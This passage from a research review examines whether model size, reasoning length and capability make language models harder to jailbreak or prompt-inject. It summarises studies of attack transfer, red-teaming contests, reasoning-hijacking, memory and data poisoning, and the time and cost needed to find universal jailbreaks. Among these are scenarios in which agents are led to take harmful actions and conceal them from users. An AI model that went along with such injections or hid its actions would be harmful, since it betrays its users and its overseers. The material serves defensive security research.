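*Share of requests on which the attack succeeded. PaLM 2 had a looser test, since any one of eight answers could count as a success.*

The companies had not published the sizes of these models, so readers cannot tell from the table how the attack's success rate varies with size. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were both leading models in 2023, yet the attack worked about 22 times as often on GPT-4 as on Claude 2. Differences in training or filtering are a more likely explanation for this gap than a difference in size.

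Zou and colleagues noticed that the attacks succeeded less often on newer models, but they warned against reading much into this. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image models had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies. The high success rate on GPT-3.5 may therefore be due to its similarity to Vicuna. They proposed training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates would rise. They also suspected that a content filter had protected Claude in some tests, and they got past Claude 2 in a few cases by preparing the conversation by hand.

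Later researchers found transfer much less reliable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the optimisation and tested the strings on 13 open models. They reproduced the result on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Strings made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot failed on the 13-billion version, and the reverse also failed. Transfer was poorest to the six models whose developers had trained them on preferences between answers, and better to several that had only imitated good answers. (The comparison of small models described earlier favoured imitation, so the type of training may matter less than how well a developer carries it out.)

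Attacks failed to transfer between the two Llama 2 models, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because Meade and colleagues had hardly any working attacks to transfer. Even when they optimised strings directly on the larger model, its rate of harmful answers rose by only 4 percentage points on average.

### Transfer within one family

Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences in training. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to optimise prompt injections on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The model acted as an assistant that could send email or move money, and an injection succeeded only if the assistant carried out the attacker's task. They then tried the same injections on larger models.

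| Model | Text optimised for one task | Text optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The drop from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters exaggerates the effect of size. Hofer and colleagues kept only injections that had worked at least once on the source model, which favours high rates there. The step from 32 billion to 235 billion is a fairer comparison. The model became seven times larger, and the success rate barely moved in one column and fell by about 6 points in the other. (The larger model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so it may be less of a step up than its total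 suggests.)

Changing the model family mattered far more than changing the model's size. GPT-5-mini, the lighter version of GPT-5, resisted attacks about as well as GPT-5 did, which is hard to explain by size alone.

Other results within families are mixed. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports that jailbreak strategies chosen on smaller models carry over "quite effectively" to larger ones in the same family. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks planted in an assistant's long-term memory. The researchers developed the attacks on GPT-5-mini and reused them unchanged on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one way of storing memories, from 60% to 35% with another, and from 85% to zero with a third. The third requires more precise formatting, so the researchers expected attacks developed on GPT-5 itself to succeed more often.

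### Why different models share weaknesses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposed that image classifiers rely on the same fine patterns. If they do, an attack on one should often work on others. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training image so that an existing classifier mistook it for another class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the whole training set now looked mislabelled.

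A new classifier trained only on these images still labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from the fine patterns that the alterations had added, because every kind of object was consistently mislabelled and so the visible objects could not have taught it the right labels. The researchers repeated this with five network designs. The designs that were better at learning these patterns were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made on the original classifier, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability brought robustness.

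The interference between overlapping features described earlier may also explain why attacks transfer between models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small artificial networks. Correlations in the training data influenced how the features overlapped. As different networks' feature arrangements became more similar, the transfer rate between them rose from 5% to 98%.

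In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open language models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each one, the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of pairs of prompts on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. They also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model.

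The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. This relationship was never weak for highly similar pairs, and it was strong for some dissimilar pairs too. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, this measures whether the same jailbreaks work best on both models, so a large model could share a small one's weak points and still be jailbroken less often.

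Angell and colleagues then ran a version of the test that Zou's team proposed, using open models instead of Claude and GPT-4. They trained one model to imitate another's answers, using only harmless instructions. In one case, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters imitated a Gemma model with 27 billion, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks made on the imitator transferred better to the model it imitated. This supports the suspicion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers had inflated the result on GPT-3.5.

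Some researchers think that models' internal representations converge as models grow. If so, larger models could share more weaknesses, but no one has measured this directly. Chance differences in training reduce this overlap, since Chang and colleagues found that even small models trained identically are often vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other, which similarity between models can't fully explain. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 attack strings on each of four models. The strings that transferred best were mainly those that pushed a model's internal activity furthest from the pattern associated with refusal. Strings made on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters worked better on a Qwen model with 3 billion than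 the Qwen strings did on Llama. The smaller model had stronger safety training, so an attack strong enough to break it was more than strong enough to break the larger one.

Models can also share weaknesses because their developers share habits. In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) optimised text to raise the marks that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to school essays. The text also raised marks from other models, including Google's Gemini, though it tended to work less well on larger ones. Much of the effect came from a single word, which the researchers traced to the way developers commonly format training conversations. A small change to the format greatly reduced the effect.

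### Why image jailbreaks rarely transferred

Many chatbots also accept images, which gives attackers another input to optimise. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models of this kind. An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on any other. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

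Attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. When models had started from identical components and then trained on overlapping data, an image made for one raised the score for harmful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. An image's effect on a model gradually faded as that model was trained further. Attacks succeeded quickly on every model when the image was made for that model, so the failures to transfer are not evidence of robustness. Greater size can't explain the failures either, because transfer also failed between models of similar size.

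In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because each of these vision models uses its own adapter to convert a picture into internal signals, whereas all language models read the same text. An optimised image is therefore more like tampering with the inside of one particular model than like sending it a message.

They illustrate this with two networks that behave identically but represent their inputs differently:

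$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the first network's internal representation of input $x$, and $w$ converts that representation into an output. The matrix $Q$ rotates the representation, but its effects cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input must then harm both equally. Adding a disturbance $\delta$ to the representation itself is different. It changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the share of the damage that carries over averages zero and has a typical size of

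$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but the experiments fit the idea. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of vision models, optimising attack text on two at a time and testing it on 14 others. The text sometimes worked on every request and sometimes on none. Attacks on internal signals failed to transfer between independently developed language models but transferred well among 13 variants of a single Llama model.

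Newer image jailbreaks have not worked much better against leading models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a jailbreak made on a 7-billion-parameter model. The jailbreak raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers from 24% to 26%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20%. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the gap in size, because attacks made on larger models had transferred better in their earlier tests, but they lacked the resources to use a source model large enough to check.

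*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial images, which are designed to be misread, transferred better when they were optimised against more models, and succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o. Attacks that make a model misread an image may therefore transfer even where attacks that have to overcome a refusal do not.

### Readable attacks

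Jailbreaks written in ordinary language seem to transfer better than odd-looking strings. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) generated readable attacks automatically and kept the 500 that worked on the most models in a group of four, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These prompts succeeded 93.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and more than 60% of the time on OpenAI's o1. Removing the smaller Llama models from the group lowered the success rate on the 70-billion-parameter model by only 0.2 percentage points, so the attacks did not depend on a weakness specific to the Llama family. The same prompts succeeded only 7% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a specialised defence, so the defence made far more difference than a ninefold increase in size.

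Whether a human wrote a jailbreak does not seem to determine how well it transfers. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) mentions a collection of more than 6,000 human-written jailbreaks shown to transfer. But when *Jailbreak Distillation* tested a well-known set of human-written jailbreaks, they succeeded only 27.4% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for plain harmful requests. Those prompts had circulated for a long time, and developers had probably trained their models against them.

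Readable attacks also usually fail against some leading models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversations that had worked on an open model with 120 billion parameters and replayed them on other models. The conversations drew harmful answers from Gemini 3 Flash 70% of the time, but from Claude Opus 4.7 only 17.5% and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 15%. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much more often on several open models. The paper lists size as one possible reason for the difference, alongside safety training and filters.

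### What a low transfer rate leaves open

The successful transfers are good evidence that small and large models share weaknesses. They don't rule out an effect of size, because an attack can transfer and still work less often, as it did on the larger Qwen3 models. Low success rates are also hard to interpret, because they depend both on how robust the new target is and on how well an attack developed on another model fits it.

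Text that Hofer and colleagues optimised on small open models succeeded against GPT-5 less than 1% of the time in their main tests. When they had another language model write prompt injections and revise them after seeing GPT-5's responses, only 4.7% of attempts succeeded. But over four separate rounds of optimisation, at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the tasks. Part of the gain over the first method may have come from using readable text.

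*Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Terra. Before the final stage of training against Terra, the attacker succeeded on 6.1% of tasks. Afterwards, it succeeded on 45.0% within ten attempts. The same trained attacker succeeded on 7.3% of tasks against GPT-5.6 Sol, a more robust and more expensive model. This roughly sixfold difference may overstate how much safer Sol is, because the attacker had not trained against it. The researchers could not afford that training, so how far the 7.3% would rise is unknown.

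## Does more computation at answering time make models harder to fool?

Longer reasoning makes a language model harder to fool mainly when the model has a clear rule to follow and its training has prepared it to apply such rules to hostile input. Extra reasoning does little against requests the rules don't cover, and it can help an attacker who can see or influence the reasoning.

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, sometimes thousands of tokens long. If it resists an attack, the cause may be the length of this reasoning, earlier training in how to reason about rules, or an attacker who used too little computation. Few experiments vary all three, so the effect of one can easily be mistaken for the effect of another.

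### OpenAI's tests with clear rules

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much reasoning they asked the models to do and, in most tests, how much effort the attacker made. They kept the models' training fixed, with no training against the attacks.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. One attack, the many-shot method, filled the prompt with examples. Another used a language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. A third directly optimised the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, which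 ordinary users cannot do.

Longer many-shot prompts succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, because a model that reasoned very little could not always carry out the attacker's more complicated instructions, such as multiplying the answer by seven. The attack on the models' internal numbers also weakened with more reasoning on nearly every task, though a strong enough version still worked at the levels of reasoning tested.

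The researchers also gave the models factual questions along with web pages containing planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. This is much closer to what people who expect reasoning to protect models would predict than the KataGo results are, since search protected KataGo only partly.

More reasoning also made the models harder for people to attack, but the improvement was smaller. Forty testers tried to get prohibited content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, then tried each prompt on the other levels.

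| Measure | Lowest level of reasoning | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

With only 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle levels mean little. The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest. If attempts were independent, an average of 22.6 attempts per success would mean a 4.4% chance of success on each attempt and about a 90% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

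### Why ambiguous rules are different

More reasoning did not help when the attacker could look for gaps in the rules. The researchers gave their attacking language model harmful topics from a benchmark called StrongREJECT and let it ask about them in any way. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues think most of these were not failures of robustness. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question the model was allowed to answer. For example, an account of how people have plagiarised academic work could help universities catch cheats as well as help someone cheat. The automatic judge counted such answers as harmful even where OpenAI's policy might permit them. The researchers based this explanation partly on reading examples after the tests, so it is less certain than the arithmetic results.

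They compare a model's rules to the law and the model to a judge. A judge with more time can apply a clear law more reliably, but extra time does not settle what the law should have said. They say a model can respond safely under attack only if it can tell instructions from other text, rules exist, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the last of these.

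Ambiguity may not be the whole explanation, because more reasoning did help with harmful requests when the attacks were fixed. The researchers combined 60 requests that clearly broke OpenAI's policy with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers. Scores rose almost steadily as the models reasoned more. The attacker that defeated every level of reasoning had vaguer targets and could also adapt, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

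### When attackers can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by making a model answer when it reached the limit and prompting it to continue if it stopped early. They kept the attacks the same, so only the defender's computation varied.

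When the researchers judged only the final answers, the results resembled OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. It protected a secret key in its instructions around 60% of the time with the shorter reasoning and 80% with the longer. In the tests with planted instructions, the prompts explicitly told the models not to follow them, so the models had a clear rule to apply. Longer reasoning made little difference with harmful requests, where the rules are less clear. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of these requests at every reasoning length.

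The researchers then checked whether the harmful material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. R1-Qwen-14B's score for resisting planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, and its score for protecting secrets fell by roughly 60%. Scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

Wu and colleagues explain this the same way as the success of repeated attack attempts. Each token of reasoning is another chance to reveal something harmful, so the total risk grows with length. If the risk is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one harmful disclosure is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000.

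This result comes partly from how the researchers measured it. Longer reasoning can only add to what has already appeared, whereas a final answer can improve if the model corrects itself. How much the extra exposure matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to steal a password needs to see it only once, and dangerous instructions are just as useful in the reasoning as in the answer. But a planted command does no harm if the model considers it and then ignores it, as Wu and colleagues accept. Their most striking figure, R1-Qwen-14B's fall from 90% to below 20%, is therefore among the least worrying in practice.

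Leading companies usually hide their models' reasoning, which removes much but not all of this risk. In one contest, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also use tools while they reason, so a bad step may take effect before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside services during their reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of tests in which Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%. These models had no real tools, so the experiment is only weak evidence about commercial systems that have them.

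### Attacks on the reasoning itself

The benefits of longer reasoning also depend on the defender controlling how long the model reasons and what it reasons about. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models reason less, which left them more vulnerable. The prompt worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview. A company could watch for unusually short reasoning, but it would also have to watch for unusually long reasoning. Except at the lowest level of requested reasoning, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case. The researchers found that in these long cases the model was often stuck in unproductive loops.

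*OverThink* (2025) describes how attackers can plant material on web pages that makes a model reason for much longer without changing its answer. The user notices nothing wrong, but the company providing the service pays for the extra computation. Attackers can therefore make a defence that relies on long reasoning more expensive to run.

Other attacks exploit a model's reasoning to change what it does. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that one such attack worked better on GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort than at minimal or high effort, so more reasoning did not steadily improve robustness. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), prompt injections aimed at the reasoning of current open models succeeded up to 50% of the time, while similar ordinary injections never succeeded.

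### Training a model to use its reasoning

OpenAI's own tests included a case where more reasoning helped only slightly. An o1 model that could read images misclassified 46% of a set of adversarial images, and with the most reasoning it still misclassified 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* attributes the small improvement to training, since its hypothesis predicts that more reasoning helps little on inputs too unlike the training data.

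To test this, the paper compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. Each answered questions about 200 altered images, first directly and then by reasoning step by step, which takes more computation. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with a little, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with a lot. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by the paper's test. Greater size did not make up for the missing training. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 billion and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 points and half a point on a harder version of the questions, and neither gain was significant.

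In a second experiment, which also varied the attacker's effort, the researchers counted how many steps of projected gradient descent it took to force a wrong answer when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255 of its range. They then added to the prompt a rule for resisting the attack, and repeated it up to five times as a crude way to make the model do more computation. The number of steps rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model with the most. Adding the rule just once raised the second model's number to 50.8, so most of that gain came from having the rule rather than from the extra computation.

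Comparisons of newer language models also suggest that training matters. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed jailbreak on several models at different levels of reasoning.

| Model | Attack success with least reasoning | With most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | about 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% | 95.2% |

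Only a few hundred tokens of reasoning lowered the attack success rate to 6.9% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Hoang and colleagues credit deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI uses to train models to recall safety rules and work out whether a request breaks them. This would explain why reasoning protected GPT-OSS-20B but made Qwen 3.6 more vulnerable. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not include a comparison of the same model with and without this training.

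Even with deliberative alignment, more reasoning did not always help. The attack succeeded against GPT-5 33.7% of the time at low effort but about half the time at medium and high effort. The 99.0% figure matches the paper's result for GPT-5 Chat, a separate version, so the drop from 99.0% to 33.7% may not be due to reasoning alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers about 95% of the time at every setting, but it wrote only around 120 tokens of reasoning each time, so the test hardly varied how much it reasoned.

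Reasoning may not correct a flaw that comes from training either. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers tampered with models' training data to plant an advertisement and a conceptual error. The advertisement appeared about 80% of the time however long a model reasoned. The error became less common as reasoning grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then returned at 4,096 and above.

### Current models with reasoning on and off

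In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared how often prompt injections succeeded against three models with reasoning switched on and off. The figures don't include the effect of the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products.

| Task | Opus 4.8, on | Opus 4.8, off | Sonnet 5, on | Sonnet 5, off | Opus 5, on | Opus 5, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% | 0.31% | 0.29% | 0.56% | 0.41% |
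| Operating a computer | 7.14% | 6.21% | 2.25% | 6.04% | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Browsing the web | 31.5% | 17.8% | 0.93% | 1.01% | 3.70% | 4.30% |

For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the attack success rate by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in browsing. Reasoning helped Sonnet 5 when it operated a computer and made little difference elsewhere. For Opus 5, turning reasoning on or off changed the rate by less than one percentage point in every task. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 had a larger effect than reasoning in all three tasks. In coding, this may partly be because the attacker had practised on earlier models, but in the computer tests it practised directly on the test cases and Opus 5 still did far better than Opus 4.8.

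Reasoning can help an attacker because it makes a model better at whatever task it takes on, including one planted by the attacker. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) offers this explanation for its results on Qwen-Flash, a commercial model from Alibaba. Switching reasoning on raised the success rate of ordinary prompt injections from 33% to 66% in banking tasks and from 27% to 44% in travel tasks. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, a little reasoning also helped the models follow the attacker's instructions, but more reasoning eventually led them to reject those instructions. The Qwen-Flash test only compared reasoning on and off, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning would have led that model to reject the injected instructions.

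Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most resisted persuasion significantly better than ordinary chatbots, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and giving in to social pressure accounted for half of the failures. A defence that relied on the models' confidence in their answers also failed, because long reasoning had made them overconfident.

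## Among leading models, do the more capable ones resist attack better?

More capable models resist attack slightly better on average. In comparisons of models from many companies, a model's score on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. The defences its developer built are a better guide. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability, because commercial models also differ in their training, filters and much else. But they cover the systems people use, and in two of the comparisons skilled attackers competed for money.

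### Two public contests

In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, invited the public to attack AI agents for a share of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without knowing which model was which. The models acted as agents with simulated tools and explicit rules in 44 scenarios. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to make it reveal another patient's details. Attackers could talk to an agent directly or use prompt injection.

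Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and at least one attack succeeded in every scenario. Prompt injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran the same set on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, even though these models had not been in the contest and nobody had designed the attacks for them.

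The researchers measured capability with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models with higher scores were somewhat harder to attack on average, but there were large exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar scores but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but it was nowhere near proportionally harder to attack. Because companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, there is much less evidence for the finding that size mattered little than for the finding about capability. Extra reasoning also had little effect. It helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

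Gray Swan's next contest, in late 2025, used only prompt injection and set attackers a harder goal. They had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, give the user a reply that hid it. In one scenario, they had to make an assistant checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

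Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks on each model also kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the attackers were running out of them. Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor result came from scenarios in which it operated a graphical interface, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time. Without those scenarios it would still have come last, but by much less.

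More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation between GPQA scores and attack success (−0.31) was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

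Capability and robustness were more closely linked within model families. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and harder to attack than its Nova 1 Premier.

### The most robust models as a source of attacks

In both contests, attacks that beat a robust model tended to work on less robust ones too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, worked on Opus 4.5, although many worked on other vulnerable models. Participants may have caused some of this overlap by adapting attacks they had found on one model for use on others.

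The weaker models therefore seem to have the same weaknesses as the strongest ones, plus others of their own. Someone who can break the best-defended model can probably break many of the rest.

In the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer were vulnerable to similar attacks, including Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The GPT pair is more informative because many of the same weaknesses remained despite a roughly tenfold increase in size.

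In the later contest, one participant's template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, with only small changes to the wording. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the models share this weakness because developers across the industry train them to follow instructions in similar ways.

### The time and money needed to break a model

Success rates in a public contest depend on who takes part and how hard they try. AISI has instead measured how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the experts found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

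The time needed to break a leading model has risen sharply in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a method that was already public. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot check how much more capable the second was.

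AISI attributes the progress to defences that companies added. OpenAI used deliberative alignment. Some companies ran separate models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, to check conversations as they happen. Companies also put more work into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

AISI said it had not seen strong evidence that more capable systems are more resilient even without additional safeguards, though one might have expected this. Using data from the 2025 contest, it calculated an $R^2$ of 0.097 between capability and robustness, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (a correlation of about 0.31). AISI concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources its developer puts into them.

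FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the attacks on KataGo, later broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a tool that recombines them automatically. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares companies by how much an attacker using this tool would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI based the estimates on several hundred thousand prompts sent to four leading models.

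Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and developing one that worked only in the cyberattack domain cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tool would cost more than $14,000. The cost of breaking a model therefore varied more than a hundredfold among these models, all of which were on the market in July 2026.

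This result is consistent with AISI's success against every system it tested, because FAR.AI's tool recombines popular techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI warned that skilled attackers would find many more successful attacks, and reported that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

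Squaring the second contest's correlation of −0.31 gives 0.096, which is close to AISI's $R^2$. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the figures come from different contests, but each is estimated from a small number of models. With 13 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.74 and +0.29 could easily have produced the observed −0.31. The second contest alone is therefore compatible with capability either protecting models strongly or making them slightly easier to attack.

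A low $R^2$ can also occur when capability matters a great deal but the models being compared are all about equally capable. Suppose that each extra point of capability lowers the attack success rate by $b$. Let $\sigma_c$ be the spread of capability among the models and $\sigma_o$ the spread in attack success due to everything else, such as training and filters. If capability is unrelated to those other causes, then

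$$R^2=\frac{b^2\sigma_c^2}{b^2\sigma_c^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

If $R^2$ starts at 0.097, tripling the spread of capability multiplies $b^2\sigma_c^2$ by nine and raises $R^2$ to about 0.49, even though the benefit of each point of capability stays the same. The contests included mainly leading models, so they provide evidence about how much capability matters among those models, but much less about how a leading model compares with one from several years earlier.

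Other problems with these comparisons could make capability look more protective than it is. Some companies with very capable models also spend heavily on safety, which would produce a correlation even if capability gave no protection. Benchmarks built from old attacks also favour newer models, which tend to be more capable and are less likely to have been the original targets. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that models attacked in Gray Swan's contests usually do worse on the benchmarks made from those contests, because attackers had tailored their attacks to them.

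Filters complicate the comparison further. FAR.AI attacked the whole system a customer would use, which can include filters as well as the model's own refusals. A developer can put the same filter around a strong model or a weak one. AISI says greater capability can also help an attacker get past a filter, for instance when the main model can read an encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

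### Successive models from one developer

Comparing models from a single company removes some of these differences, and Anthropic has published the most useful figures. In late 2025, it tested its browser assistant with an automated attacker that tried and combined many prompt injection techniques already known to work. The attacker targeted each model alone and then with two versions of the surrounding safeguards.

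| Model | Attack success, model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

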